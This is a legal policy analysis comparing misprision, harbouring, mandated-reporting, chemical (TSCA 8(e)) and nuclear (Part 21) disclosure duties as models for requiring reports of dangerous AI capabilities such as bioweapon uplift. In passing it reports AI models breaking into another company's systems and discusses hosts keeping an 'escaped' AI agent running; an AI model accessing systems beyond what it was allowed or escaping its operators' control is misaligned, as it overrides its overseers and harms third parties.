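The theft of a model could follow the Uber pattern almost exactly if intruders copied the weights and the developer paid them to sign a paper calling the theft a security test. Executives who knew the truth and arranged the paper would be in much the same position as Sullivan. Nothing in *Sullivan* suggests that the contractor's own confidentiality agreement is a crime, since the contractor signed it before the tests and it does not disguise anything. Staying silent because of the agreement looks like a failure to report, which section 4 does not punish by itself.

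The underlying felony could also be a false statement to the government, as in *Olson*, where the lie was about dairy equipment. If a developer knew of the contractor's result and told a federal agency that its model gave beginners no help with biological weapons, the developer could be committing a felony punishable by up to five years in prison. A contractor who knew of the lie and rewrote a test report to match it would risk a misprision charge. The law can therefore require anyone who answers the government's questions to be honest about a dangerous capability, without requiring anyone to volunteer the information.

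An AI model cannot commit a felony by itself. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did things that would be crimes if a person did them, but federal computer-crime law applies to people and organisations that intend the access. Nobody at OpenAI had directed the break-in. If no person had the required intent, there was no felony to conceal.

Misprision of treason is a separate American offence, with a maximum sentence of seven years in prison. It applies to someone who owes allegiance to the United States, knows that another person has committed treason and conceals it instead of reporting it to the President, a governor or a judge. Treason means making war on the United States or helping its enemies, and courts have usually taken "enemies" to mean countries or groups in open hostilities with it. A developer's employee who gave a model to a wartime enemy might be committing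 treason, but one who sold it to a foreign rival in peacetime probably would not be.

### How the United Kingdom came to punish silence

English law used to be stricter than American law. In *Sykes v. Director of Public Prosecutions* (1961), the House of Lords held that a person could commit misprision of felony just by failing to report a felony. One judge worried about absurd results, such as a duty to tell the police about boys stealing apples, and thought the offence should cover only crimes that an ordinary law-abiding citizen would realise they ought to report.

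Parliament soon ended misprision of felony by abolishing the distinction between felonies and lesser crimes in the *Criminal Law Act 1967*, though misprision of treason survived. The Act instead punishes accepting money or any other benefit for staying silent. This offence applies to anyone who knows or believes that another person has committed a serious offence and has information that might help convict them, and it carries up to two years in prison. People may still accept reasonable compensation for loss or injury.

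The contractor's fee is not a payment of this kind, because nobody has committed an offence. An English employee who accepted a bonus to keep quiet about a colleague's theft of model weights would be at greater legal risk, because accepting the bonus in return for silence could itself be an offence, even if the employee did nothing to conceal the theft.

Parliament went back to punishing silence itself when the crime is terrorism. According to the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 Explanatory Notes*, a 1989 Act already contained such an offence, but it covered only terrorism connected with Northern Ireland. The 2001 Act removed that limit by adding section 38B to the *Terrorism Act 2000*. The section requires people to give the police, as soon as reasonably practicable, any information they know or believe might be of material assistance in preventing another person's act of terrorism,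 or in catching or convicting a terrorist. The maximum sentence has been ten years since 2019, and the accused must prove any reasonable excuse.

Prosecutors often charge people close to the plotters. The Crown Prosecution Service statement *Girlfriend and mother convicted over failure to disclose Islamist terror plans* (2025) reported the convictions of two women on two counts each. In February 2026 a court sentenced Bilel Saadaoui, whose brother Walid had planned with another man to fire automatic rifles into a march by Manchester's Jewish community. Bilel knew of the plan and had received a copy of Walid's will and the keys to his safe.

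In *R -v- Saadaoui, Hussein & Saadaoui*, Mr Justice Wall (2026) accepted that Bilel did not intend to carry out any attack himself. He found that Bilel had stayed silent partly out of family loyalty and partly because he shared some of his brother's views. The plotters' supplier was an undercover officer and the guns could not fire, but Wall reduced the sentence only modestly to reflect that no attack took place. After credit for time on curfew, he imposed five years and 165 days in custody, plus a year on licence.

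Section 38B probably does not cover the contractor, because a court would want some sign of an actual plot and the contractor has none, especially while the model is still inside the company. The section refers to the commission of "an act of terrorism" by another person, and all the convictions described above involved plots by people the accused knew. If a general danger were enough, a chemistry teacher with worrying knowledge might have to report it too. A prosecutor could still argue that the word "might" is broad, and that telling the police about a model that teaches people to make weapons might help to prevent a future attack.

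That would change if the contractor saw a conversation in which a user appeared to be planning an attack. In Britain the contractor would probably have to go to the police, even if the user had not yet obtained any materials. The confidentiality agreement would be a weak excuse, because a private contract should not override a criminal statute. In the United States, section 4 would not require a report.

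### Harbouring

Federal law has several harbouring offences, which differ most in how much the accused must know.

| Statute | Whom the accused shelters | Required state of mind | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 1071 | Someone wanted on a federal arrest warrant | Knowledge or notice of the warrant | 1 year, or 5 for a felony warrant or a convicted fugitive |
| 18 U.S.C. 2339 | Someone who has committed, or is about to commit, a listed terrorism-related crime | Knowledge, or reasonable grounds to believe it | 10 years |
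| 8 U.S.C. 1324 | A foreign national who is in the country unlawfully | Knowledge, or reckless disregard of the fact | 5 years, or 10 if done for profit; longer if someone is hurt or killed |

Section 1071 is the narrowest, because it applies only once a warrant exists and only to someone who does something to hide the fugitive from arrest. A friend who lets a burglar sleep on the sofa before then has not broken it. Section 2339 covers crimes that have not happened yet, and its list includes biological weapons offences. A landlord who hid a tenant could be guilty if the landlord had good reason to think the tenant was about to make a biological weapon, even without knowing for certain.

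Under section 1324, "reckless disregard" means ignoring a serious risk that the person is in the country unlawfully. Courts disagree about how much help counts as harbouring. In *United States v. Costello* (2012), the federal appeals court in Chicago overturned the conviction of a woman who had lived with her boyfriend, ruling that sharing a home with him did not amount to giving him refuge from the authorities.

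Helping an offender after the crime can also make someone an accessory after the fact. Fisher described an earlier Ninth Circuit case about a man who had committed a crime by having a gun after a felony conviction. To convict a person who had helped him, the government had to prove that the helper knew about both the gun and the conviction. The English equivalent, in the *Criminal Law Act 1967*, covers any act meant to impede an offender's arrest or prosecution. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, for helping someone who has committed one of the most serious crimes.

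All these offences concern people. A court cannot issue an arrest warrant for a model, and a model has no immigration status. So a cloud company that knowingly kept an escaped AI agent running on its servers would not be harbouring it under any of these statutes. If a person had stolen the model and copied it to those servers, the ordinary harbouring rules would apply if the company hid the thief. Trade-secret law might also apply to the stolen copy, but mainly to hosts who meant to profit from it at the owner's expense.

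To punish people for knowingly hosting a dangerous or escaped system, a legislature would need to create a new offence, and these statutes offer different models. An offence based on section 1071 would apply only after an official notice had identified the system, much as a warrant identifies a fugitive. That would suit cloud companies, which run huge numbers of programs for customers and often cannot tell what each one is. But it would not cover a system that officials had not yet heard of.

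A reasonable-grounds test like section 2339's would make hosts liable sooner, but it would also push companies to inspect their customers' work. Recklessness might be a workable compromise, since a host could not ignore plain warnings but would not have to look for them. However, a harbouring offence only forbids helping. A host that discovered an escaped model and deleted it without telling anyone would have complied, and the government would never learn of the escape unless the legislature added a duty to report.

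### Self-incrimination

A duty to report can force people to reveal their own crimes. The Fifth Amendment prevents the US government from compelling anyone to give testimony that could help convict them. On that basis, the Ninth Circuit held in *United States v. King* (1968) that a person who helped with a felony cannot be guilty of misprision for failing to report it if reporting it would have exposed them to prosecution.

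The Supreme Court has accepted the self-incrimination argument against some reporting laws but not others. In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), it held that a professional gambler could refuse to register with the tax authorities, because gambling was widely illegal and registering amounted to a confession. Three years later, in *California v. Byers*, it upheld a law that required drivers to stop after an accident and give their names. There was no majority opinion, but the plurality stressed that the law applied to motorists in general and that most accidents involve no crime.

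A duty to report dangerous capabilities would be more like the accident law. Testing a model is legal, and a finding that it could help someone make a weapon does not normally incriminate the tester. The self-incrimination objection would be stronger for someone who discovered the capability by breaking into the developer's systems, or who produced a dangerous agent to check the instructions. A restriction on using the report against the person who made it could solve that problem if it also covered evidence that prosecutors found through the report.

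The Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that a corporation has no privilege against self-incrimination, because the state creates corporations and must be able to check whether they have abused the powers it gave them. The Court extended the rule in *Braswell v. United States* (1988), holding that the only shareholder of several companies had to hand over their records even if doing so might incriminate him. Prosecutors could not, however, tell a jury that he had personally produced them.

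The same rule could apply to the contractor's notes. If the contractor works through a company, even one with a single owner, the company must produce its records when the government demands them. A freelancer with no company may be able to refuse if producing the notes would itself be incriminating. Neither contractor has to answer questions aloud when the answers would incriminate them personally. If a statute requires a developer to explain a test result and the responsible engineer refuses for that reason, the developer must find someone else who can answer.

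## Mandated reporters: child abuse and dangerous patients

American criminal law generally doesn't require people to report other people's crimes, but it makes exceptions for some jobs. A teacher who suspects that a parent is beating a pupil must report it, and in many states a therapist must act when a patient threatens to kill someone. These duties are the closest existing model for a duty on the contractor, because they bind individuals and apply before anyone has proved anything. Researchers have also tried to measure the effects of these duties, whereas the effects of the AI incident laws cannot yet be measured.

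### What a mandated reporter must do

Federal law requires every state to make certain people report known or suspected child abuse. About 46 states list the professions that must report, according to Child Welfare Information Gateway's *Mandatory Reporting of Child Abuse and Neglect* (2023), a federal survey of state laws. All of them include health workers, 44 include school staff, 29 include clergy and six include computer technicians. About 17 states require everyone to report, and four of those (Indiana, New Jersey, North Carolina and Wyoming) don't list any professions.

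California requires listed professionals to report when, in the course of their work, they learn of a child whom they know or reasonably suspect to be a victim of abuse or neglect. Under the statutory definition, reproduced by the advocacy group CHILD USA, suspicion is reasonable if the facts could lead a reasonable person with the same training and experience to suspect abuse. The professional does not have to be certain or have medical evidence. The text published by Kaufman, a legal academic, requires a phone call immediately or as soon as practicable and a written report within 36 hours.

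A mandated reporter who fails to report child abuse in California commits a misdemeanour, punishable by up to six months in jail, a $1,000 fine or both, according to Child Welfare Information Gateway's *Penalties for Failure to Report and False Reporting of Child Abuse* (2019). If the reporter knew of the abuse and deliberately hid the failure to report it, the offence continues until the authorities discover it. Where state reporting laws specify penalties, Child Welfare Information Gateway found jail terms of 30 days to five years, and Florida treats failure to report as a felony.

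Federal law also requires states to protect people who report in good faith. California goes further for listed professionals, who cannot be sued or prosecuted over a report that the law requires. But under Public.Law's *Penal Code section 11172*, people who report voluntarily can be liable for a false report if they knew it was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true.

States differ on how the duty applies to employees. In 17 states the law makes clear that an employer's internal policy does not relieve an employee of the duty to report, and 12 states forbid employers from preventing or discouraging a report. But in nine states the employee tells the head of the institution, who must then make the report. The contractor's confidentiality agreement likewise allows a report to the developer, but the developer does not have to pass the finding on.

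### Do more reports find more abuse?

Ho, Gross and Bettencourt (2017), in *Universal mandatory reporting policies and the odds of identifying child physical abuse*, tested whether requiring everyone to report suspected abuse identifies more cases. They used national records of 204,414 children reported as suspected victims of physical abuse in 2013. States with this requirement had no higher rate of total or confirmed reports than other states. Non-professionals were more likely to make reports in those states, but the authorities were less likely to confirm any given report, and this drop was almost twice as large for non-professionals as for professionals.

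The comparison covers a single year, so it cannot show that universal duties caused the difference. States that require everyone to report may also investigate differently or apply a stricter standard for confirming abuse. The comparison is better evidence against a large benefit from universal reporting than for any harm.

Results for neglect are less clear. *Universal reporting laws and child maltreatment report rates in large U.S. counties* (Palusci and Vandervort, 2014) found that universal reporting was associated with more confirmed maltreatment only for neglect. The research organisation Child Trends concluded from 2019 federal data that mandated-reporting policies do not make reports of neglect more accurate. Both findings could be right, since a state can confirm more cases while confirming a smaller share of its reports.

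Child welfare agencies have to sort through a large volume of reports. In the year to September 2024, they received an estimated 4.365 million referrals nationwide, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a blogger's analysis of the federal data. Staff accepted 47.1% of them for a response, down from 57.6% in 2017. Among the children who received an investigation or a milder alternative, agencies classed 15.8% as victims and found the allegations unsubstantiated for 56.2%. Most of the rest either were on a track that ends without a finding or were not the subject of an allegation. In total, agencies identified 532,228 victims.

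Mandatory reporting did not produce all of these referrals, since neighbours, relatives and many teachers would call without a legal duty. Still, professionals made over 70% of the referrals that agencies accepted in 2023, according to Child Trends' *Referrals to Child Welfare Agencies for Child Maltreatment Continue to Rise*.

An unsubstantiated report may also be true. Child Welfare Monitor points out that the youngest children cannot describe what happened to them, and cites research in which unconfirmed reports predicted later reports almost as well as confirmed ones did. Confirmation also depends on local rules. Maine's rate of confirmed victims is more than ten times New Jersey's, which is hard to explain by differences in parents' behavior. This is also a problem for Ho and colleagues, who used confirmation to measure success.

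Even with millions of referrals a year, experts disagree about whether abuse is falling. *Updated Trends in Child Maltreatment, 2024* (Finkelhor and Saito, 2026) treats the long decline in confirmed cases as encouraging and notes that it happened while reports rose. Child Welfare Monitor suspects instead that agencies have become less willing to intervene. New York, for example, now requires stronger evidence to confirm a case.

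Weak reports burden families as well as agencies. ProPublica and NBC News found that agencies investigate the families of 3.5 million children each year, and that caseworkers sometimes pressure families to let them in without a court order.

Better wording may not fix this, because professionals interpret the same words differently. *Survey on Reporting of Child Abuse by Pediatricians* (Berthold, Clemens and colleagues, 2022) compared doctors in the United States with doctors in Germany, where reporting is not compulsory. It concluded that doctors' inconsistent thresholds for suspicion influenced reporting more than the law did.

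States can also reduce reports by restricting who may make them. Texas and Arkansas banned anonymous reports shortly before the 2024 federal fiscal year began, and referrals fell by about 6% and 10% respectively. The bans may have caused the drop, but these figures do not show how many of the missing reports were about children in real danger.

### Tarasoff and the duty to protect

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came back from Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore asked the campus police to help have Poddar committed. Officers detained Poddar, decided that he was rational and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then ordered no further action to confine him.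 Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her on 27 October.

Her parents alleged these facts, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), a majority of the Supreme Court of California held that they could sue on them. If a therapist determines that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone, or should have determined this by the standards of the profession, the therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. This could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step.

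The majority based the duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient, an exception to the common-law rule that people need not protect strangers. The campus police had no such relationship with Poddar or Tarasoff, so they had no duty to warn her, even though Moore had told them Poddar was dangerous.

Psychiatric associations argued that therapists cannot reliably predict violence and are wrong more often than right. The majority answered that unnecessary warnings were "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives they might save. Justice Mosk agreed that the parents could sue, but only because Moore had predicted the killing. He would not have held therapists liable for failing to foresee violence.

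Justice Clark, dissenting, predicted that the duty would cause a net increase in violence. He argued that potentially violent people would avoid treatment, or hide their thoughts from the therapist, if they knew the therapist might repeat what they said. He also argued that therapists would protect themselves by issuing too many warnings or committing harmless patients to hospital.

The court described a "duty to warn" in a 1974 opinion and widened it to a duty to protect in 1976. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006*, a review of later cases, cites a legal analyst who doubted that the new wording changed much in practice.

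A more important difference is between a duty to warn and permission to warn. Confidentiality rules normally forbid therapists to repeat what patients tell them. A permissive law lifts that ban when a patient is dangerous but leaves the decision to the therapist, whereas a mandatory law makes the therapist liable for staying silent. *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (Edwards 2011), an economics dissertation, classed ten states and the District of Columbia as permissive and most of the others as mandatory. Mandatory laws often apply only in narrow circumstances. Arizona's, for instance, applies only when a patient explicitly threatens imminent serious harm to an identifiable victim and appears able and willing to carry out the threat.

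### Did the duty to warn cost lives?

Clark's prediction can be tested because states adopted different rules in different years. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards 2014), the published version of part of the dissertation, estimated that mandatory laws raised the homicide rate by 5%, or about 0.4 deaths per 100,000 people.

According to the dissertation, Edwards compared each state's homicide rate before and after it adopted a law, using figures for 1981 to 2003 that came mainly from death certificates. The model controlled for national changes, each state's own trend, and influences such as unemployment, drugs and police spending. Permissive laws had no statistically significant effect. The estimated effect of mandatory laws was larger when Edwards left out killings by strangers, as one would expect if the laws worked through threats against identifiable people. The laws mostly did not predict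 manslaughter, robbery or car theft, which makes a general crime wave a less likely explanation for the homicide results.

This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Edwards did not observe whether patients stopped confiding or therapists turned risky patients away. The effect is also surprisingly large. Edwards cites a British estimate that people in recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides. If the American share were similar, a 5% rise in all homicides would mean this group committed 50% more. Edwards notes that the affected group should be larger, since it includes people whom the laws deter from treatment. But economists have since shown that this type of comparison can mislead when states adopt a law at different times and its effects change over the years.

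Surveys give some direct support for the mechanism. In a 1978 survey, a quarter of therapists said patients had become more reluctant to discuss violent thoughts. In a 1993 survey, 60% thought patients were at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive information. Edwards warns that therapists had a motive to exaggerate, because the duty exposed them to lawsuits. *Why Exempting Negligent Doctors May Reduce Suicide* (Dillbary, Edwards and Vars, 2018) found signs that making psychiatrists liable for patients' suicides may also backfire. Edwards worked on both studies, so this is not independent confirmation.

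### AI testers as mandated reporters

The contractor is not a mandated reporter under any of these laws. The discovery does not involve an abused child, a patient or an identifiable victim. In five states, however, a computer technician must report a computer-generated image of a child in real or simulated sexual conduct. If a court treated model testers as technicians, the contractor might have to report such an image if the model produced one, but not instructions for a biological weapon.

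The example of computer technicians suggests that a legislature could add AI testers to a list of mandated reporters without first creating a licensed profession. Licensing would still have some advantages, because a professional standard would help courts decide what a competent tester should have noticed, and a licensing body could discipline a tester who stayed silent. In Maryland, an agency that suspects a health worker, police officer or educator of failing to report abuse must complain to that person's licensing authority. However, licensing would not cover a customer or an amateur who found the same capability.

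If California's immunity rule covered AI testers, it would solve the contractor's most immediate problem, because the developer could not win damages for a report the law required, whatever the confidentiality agreement said.

The trigger for reporting is harder to choose. Under a reasonable-suspicion rule, the contractor would have to call the authorities as soon as the transcripts looked alarming. The Amazon uplift trial suggests that officials could then expect many reports that better tests would not confirm. A child welfare agency can send a caseworker to see the family, but an agency that receives AI reports would need access to the model and staff able to test it before it could tell which reports mattered.

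A fairly low threshold for reporting can still be defended. An unnecessary report about a model takes some of the developer's time and risks a leak, while one about a parent can bring investigators into a family's home. If a missed capability could contribute to mass deaths, the *Tarasoff* majority's argument that saving lives justifies some unnecessary warnings is stronger here than it was for therapists. The law could limit weak reports by binding only people who test models for a living and requiring them to include their evidence.

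The trigger also affects what testers choose to find out. If the duty began only with actual knowledge, as Mosk wanted for therapists, a tester could avoid it by not asking the model a follow-up question. The majority's rule would still apply to that tester, because it covers what a competent professional should have realised. But it would also encourage nervous testers to report anything doubtful, as Clark expected psychiatrists to do.

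Developers, like patients, can decide how much to reveal. A developer that knew its contractors had to report to the state might not give them the helpful-only version of a model, or might leave biology out of their assignments. Some companies might test less. The duty could also discourage conversations inside the company. An engineer with a vague worry might not ask a biologist colleague whether it was serious if the biologist would then have to report it.

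Permission to report should discourage less of this than a duty would, because the tester could use judgement about doubtful results. A permissive law could override the confidentiality agreement and give the contractor immunity without punishing silence. Edwards's results are consistent with permissive laws doing less harm, though the estimates are too imprecise to show that these laws do none. But a contractor who hopes to work for the developer again would have a strong reason not to report, and could no longer tell the developer that the law required it.

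## Chemical makers and nuclear suppliers that learn of a hazard

A developer that finds a dangerous capability would be reporting on its own product, unlike a teacher or therapist, who reports on other people. American chemical companies have had a duty to report on their own products since 1977. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires anyone who makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical to inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. The duty applies even if the chemical has not hurt anybody, whereas the AI incident laws generally require a report only after an incident.

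According to the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*, Congress meant section 8(e) to address the concern that manufacturers had not promptly disclosed dangers such as those of vinyl chloride, which caused a rare liver cancer in workers.

### How EPA reads the duty

In non-binding guidance, EPA (2003) judges whether a risk is substantial by how serious the effect is and how likely it is to occur. The more serious the effect, the less the likelihood matters. For cancer, birth defects and death, EPA treats a chemical's presence in commerce as enough evidence of exposure. Companies may not weigh a chemical's economic benefits against the risk.

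Inconclusive or preliminary results can be reportable, but they must reliably link the effect to the chemical. In 1991 EPA complained that some companies were weighing an alarming study against their other evidence and wrongly deciding not to report it. In its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991), EPA told companies to consider reporting a significant rise in tumours in an animal study without first weighing it against other evidence. The same applied to serious toxic effects from a chemical still in research and development, even if the company believed that nobody had come into contact with it.

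EPA interprets "immediately" as within 30 calendar days; before 2003, the limit was 15 working days. A company must report a dangerous spill by telephone as soon as it knows about it. The 30 days start when any officer or employee who can understand the significance of the information obtains it, so managers cannot delay the deadline by putting off a formal finding. Old information can also be reportable. A 1994 legal manual, *A Practitioner's Guide to the Toxic Substances Control Act*, gives the example of a toxicologist who clears out some files and finds a memo from before the Act about severe health effects from a company chemical.

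Employees who understand the significance of such information also have a personal duty to report it. The company can take over that duty by setting up an internal reporting procedure, but it must then tell the employee in writing whether it passed the report to EPA. If it did not, it must also tell the employee of the right to report to EPA directly. The officials in charge of reporting remain personally liable. California's SB 53 similarly gives some employees of large AI developers a monthly update on any danger they report through the company's internal channel.

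The volume of reports is manageable. EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment* puts it at 552 notices a year from about 35 companies and other filers, and estimates that the agency spends about 4,000 staff hours handling them. A duty that covers only what companies learn about their own products produces far fewer reports than child welfare agencies receive. Those agencies get millions of referrals from whole professions and the public about other people's conduct.

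### DuPont and PFOA

DuPont began using PFOA, a synthetic chemical, in 1951 to make Teflon-related products at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. In 1981 it studied pregnant workers and their babies and obtained the first direct human evidence that PFOA crosses the placenta. By 1987 it understood that tap water in nearby homes contained more PFOA than its own community guideline allowed, and it confirmed this in 1988 and 1991. DuPont did not give EPA the placenta results or the water results.

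In 1997 EPA asked DuPont, under the terms of a hazardous waste permit, for "known toxicological information" about PFOA. DuPont replied without mentioning the 1981 data. EPA finally learned of the data in March 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained DuPont's documents in a class action over contaminated drinking water. A memorandum that EPA wrote in support of the eventual settlement describes the information at issue under section 8(e):

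| What DuPont had | When it obtained this | How EPA got it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that PFOA passes from mother to fetus | 1981 | From Bilott, 2001 |
| Tests of tap water in nearby homes | 1987 to 1991 | From Bilott, 2001 |
| Three studies of rats that inhaled related chemicals | 1997 | From DuPont during settlement talks, December 2004 |
| Blood tests on 12 residents, showing 15.7 to 128 parts per billion of PFOA against a national average of about 5 | Summer 2004 | From Bilott, September 2004 |
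| Blood tests on ten more residents | 2004 | From DuPont, December 2004 |

EPA did not have to prove that PFOA had made anyone ill. For the 1981 data alone, the maximum daily fines over nearly twenty years came to $183.8 million, but EPA doubted that it could win that much. A judge might have decided that DuPont's silence had not directly disrupted the agency's work on risk, which would have cut the maximum to about $6.1 million. A five-year time limit might have cut the $183.8 million to $16.6 million, or barred the claim. DuPont was also ready to argue that it had already submitted similar data from animals, and that the human data merely confirmed them.

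In a 2005 settlement, DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million and spend another $6.25 million on chemical research and on science safety in local schools. According to ENR's *DuPont to Pay $10 Million Penalty in Settlement with EPA*, the company settled "without any admission of liability". The penalty was the largest administrative penalty EPA had ever obtained, but less than 6% of the theoretical maximum for the 1981 data.

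EPA reported that companies sent in significantly more information after it filed its first complaint against DuPont in July 2004. The claim is plausible, though EPA gave no figures and was defending its settlement at the time. EPA later relied partly on material from the settlement when it issued drinking-water orders concerning the plant.

The case is less encouraging about detecting a failure to report. The 1981 data came to light because people who believed DuPont had contaminated their water sued the company, and their lawyer read its files. If nobody has used a dangerous capability, there are no victims who could sue. Without inspections or an employee willing to speak, a developer could easily stay silent for as long as DuPont did.

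### The audit programme of the 1990s

By 1991 EPA suspected that many companies were holding studies they were legally required to report. Some companies said the agency's penalties, which could reach $25,000 a day, discouraged them from looking through their old files. EPA therefore offered a one-time deal. A company that searched its files and handed over what it found would pay $15,000 for each study involving effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to a total of $1 million. In return, EPA would give up its other claims over the late reporting of those studies.

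In the end, 123 companies settled on these terms and submitted about 10,500 notices. EPA had received 16,063 notices in total by June 2005, so the programme accounted for nearly two-thirds of the reports in the first 28 years of section 8(e).

Companies may have concealed fewer than 10,500 dangers. A company reached the $1 million cap after submitting 167 animal studies, and every further study gained it protection at no extra cost, so some companies presumably sent in anything doubtful. Even so, the response suggests that ordinary enforcement had missed a great deal, and that a known, limited penalty persuaded companies to look for unreported studies.

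Wei and Heim observe that reporting systems rarely work for both punishing companies and learning from them, because the threat of fines deters reports. The audit programme partly achieved both by setting the fines in advance. A similar offer could help if a new AI law covered capabilities that developers had already found. Such offers would have to be rare, though, or companies would hold back reports until the next one.

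The terms would also need to be clear. EPA suspended its guidance on environmental contamination in 1991 because of questions from companies, and did not finish the replacement until 2003. DuPont had joined the programme and later argued that EPA had waived its right to penalise the company over the tap-water tests. The judge had "great difficulty making sense" of the documents, and EPA agreed to seek penalties on that point only for 1992 to 1996.

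### The nuclear rule

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has a reporting rule in Part 21 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Part 21 covers companies that build, own or operate nuclear facilities or supply safety-related parts for them. A company's directors and responsible officers (executives with authority over the work) are personally required to notify the NRC, which can fine any of them who knowingly and consciously fails to do so. Federal law separately protects nuclear workers from retaliation.

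Under Part 21 a company starts with a deviation, which is a departure from the technical requirements in the purchase documents. A deviation in a part that the supplier has delivered is a defect if it could create a substantial safety hazard, meaning a major reduction in the protection of the public. As with section 8(e), there does not have to have been an accident. The rule sets a series of deadlines:

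1. The company has 60 days from discovering a deviation to evaluate whether it could create a substantial safety hazard. If it needs longer, it must send the NRC an interim report within those 60 days.
2. Once the evaluation finds a defect, staff have five working days to inform a director or responsible officer.
3. That person has two days to give the NRC an initial notification, and 30 days to send a written report.

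Part 21's separate period for evaluation would suit AI. Section 8(e) gives a company 30 days both to decide whether its evidence is good enough and to send the report, which may be too little time for an uplift trial. Under Part 21, a company whose trial was still running would have to send the regulator an interim report within 60 days.

The NRC dates discovery from when a company completes the document that first identifies the deviation, so a company that is slow to write that document has longer to report. Companies have also confused the duty to report defects with the duty to report events. In 2011 the NRC's inspector general found that the operators of more than a quarter of American reactors did not normally report a defect unless it also met the threshold for reporting an event. An AI developer subject to both an incident law and a capability law might make the same mistake.

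### Does the duty reward ignorance?

A company that never tests a chemical has nothing to report under section 8(e). EPA accepts that the section does not require companies to search for information or make extraordinary efforts to get it. The section does cover information that a prudent person in the same position would be expected to have, but that standard adds little when nobody has run the study.

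The pattern of reporting fits the objection. Nearly all notices come from large and medium-sized companies, mainly because they can afford toxicity tests. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by Congress's audit office, found that companies generally did not voluntarily test new chemicals before submitting them for EPA review. In the early years of those reviews, about half of the companies' submissions contained no toxicity data.

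None of this proves that section 8(e) caused the lack of testing. Toxicity studies are expensive, and a bad result can lead to lawsuits and lost sales whether or not the company has to report it. The companies' 1991 complaint is more direct evidence, although it concerned old files rather than new tests, and the companies had an interest in lower fines.

Companies can also avoid unwelcome knowledge without skipping a required test. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found a "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge despite formal compliance. An AI company could do much the same by running the usual question sets but never commissioning the trial that would establish whether its model has a dangerous capability.

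AI developers have reasons to test their products that chemical makers often lack. They want to know what their models can do, and so do their customers and investors. But those reasons apply more to coding or mathematics than to weapons, where finding a capability only creates problems for the developer. A duty to report would give developers another reason not to test for weapons capabilities, so it needs to be paired with a duty to test.

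The Toxic Substances Control Act gave EPA power to require tests, but the agency used it slowly. GAO (1980) found that nearly four years after the Act took effect, no chemicals had gone through testing under it and basic data were missing for most of the roughly 55,000 in use. By the early 1990s, according to GAO, EPA had reviewed test data on 16 chemicals and decided to take no further action on eight of them. EPA was slow partly because it usually had to make a formal rule for each test, and first had to show that the chemical might be dangerous or that it reached many people. Congress relaxed these requirements in 2016 by letting EPA order tests directly.

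Minimum standards for assessment reached many more chemicals than the test rules had. In the late 1990s EPA asked companies to volunteer a basic set of screening data on widely used chemicals, and planned to propose rules for any chemical that nobody volunteered to cover. EPA reported that by November 1999 more than 230 companies and 62 consortia had committed to cover over 3,000 chemicals, though these were promises of basic data rather than finished studies. The European Union made minimum data compulsory in 2006 with its REACH regulation, which generally bars companies from selling a tonne or more of a chemical a year without first submitting the data. Regulators there still find gaps in many of the files they check.

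Nuclear suppliers are less able to avoid looking for defects, because the NRC's quality assurance rules require inspection and testing of safety-related parts. An inspector can compare a valve with its specification, but there is no agreed limit on a model's biological knowledge. An AI regulator would therefore have to name the dangers that every developer must test for and set a minimum standard for the tests. It would also need the power to order a better test without first proving that the model was dangerous. EPA lacked the equivalent power over chemicals for forty years.

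### The contractor under each rule

Neither rule covers the contractor's discovery, because an AI model is neither a chemical nor a reactor part. If Congress copied section 8(e) for AI, the developer would probably have to report the discovery. EPA treats serious findings from research and development as reportable, so the developer would not be excused because the model was unreleased. Nor could it easily dismiss the result by arguing that the public would never get the helpful-only version.

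It would be harder to decide whether the evidence reliably attributed the danger to the model. Alarming transcripts alone might not, but the contractor's comparison with a search engine strengthens the case, and the duty to report would not depend on a finished uplift trial. The developer would have 30 days to report from when an employee who understood the result received it. The 30 days might even start when the contractor obtained the result, since EPA expects companies to find out what their agents have learned.

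The contractor would have no personal duty to report under such a law, because they neither make nor distribute the model. EPA accepts voluntary notices from people who have no duty to report, but it receives only about five a year, and an invitation to report does not override a confidentiality agreement.

EPA publishes section 8(e) notices on a website, leaving out confidential business information, and the Act limits how far companies can keep health and safety data secret. Publication helps workers and neighbours protect themselves from a chemical, but copying this practice for AI would be dangerous because a public notice about the contractor's model would create an information hazard.

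An AI rule modeled on Part 21, the nuclear rule, would cover the contractor, because Part 21 also covers companies that supply safety-related testing services. A contractor that could not evaluate the finding would have five working days to pass it to the developer, which would then have to evaluate it. But the finding might not qualify as a defect, because a model that explains how to make a weapon may still meet all its specifications, and this one has not yet reached a customer.

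Section 8(e)'s trigger is therefore better for AI, because it depends on how dangerous the product is rather than on whether it is faulty. A legislature could combine that trigger with Part 21's deadlines and personal liability. The developer would then have 60 days to evaluate the contractor's finding or send an interim report, and its executives could face fines if they knowingly kept the finding from the government.

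## Select agents and dual-use research in biology

American law requires a hospital laboratory to tell the government if it finds plague bacteria in a patient's blood sample, even if nobody has broken a rule. Unlike chemical makers, which report on products they chose to make, a laboratory can acquire this duty by chance. The duty is part of the rules on select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the government lists as severe threats to public, animal or plant health. Separate policies cover dangerous research results, such as when an experiment makes a virus spread more easily, and their main sanction is the loss of federal funding.

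### Who may hold a select agent

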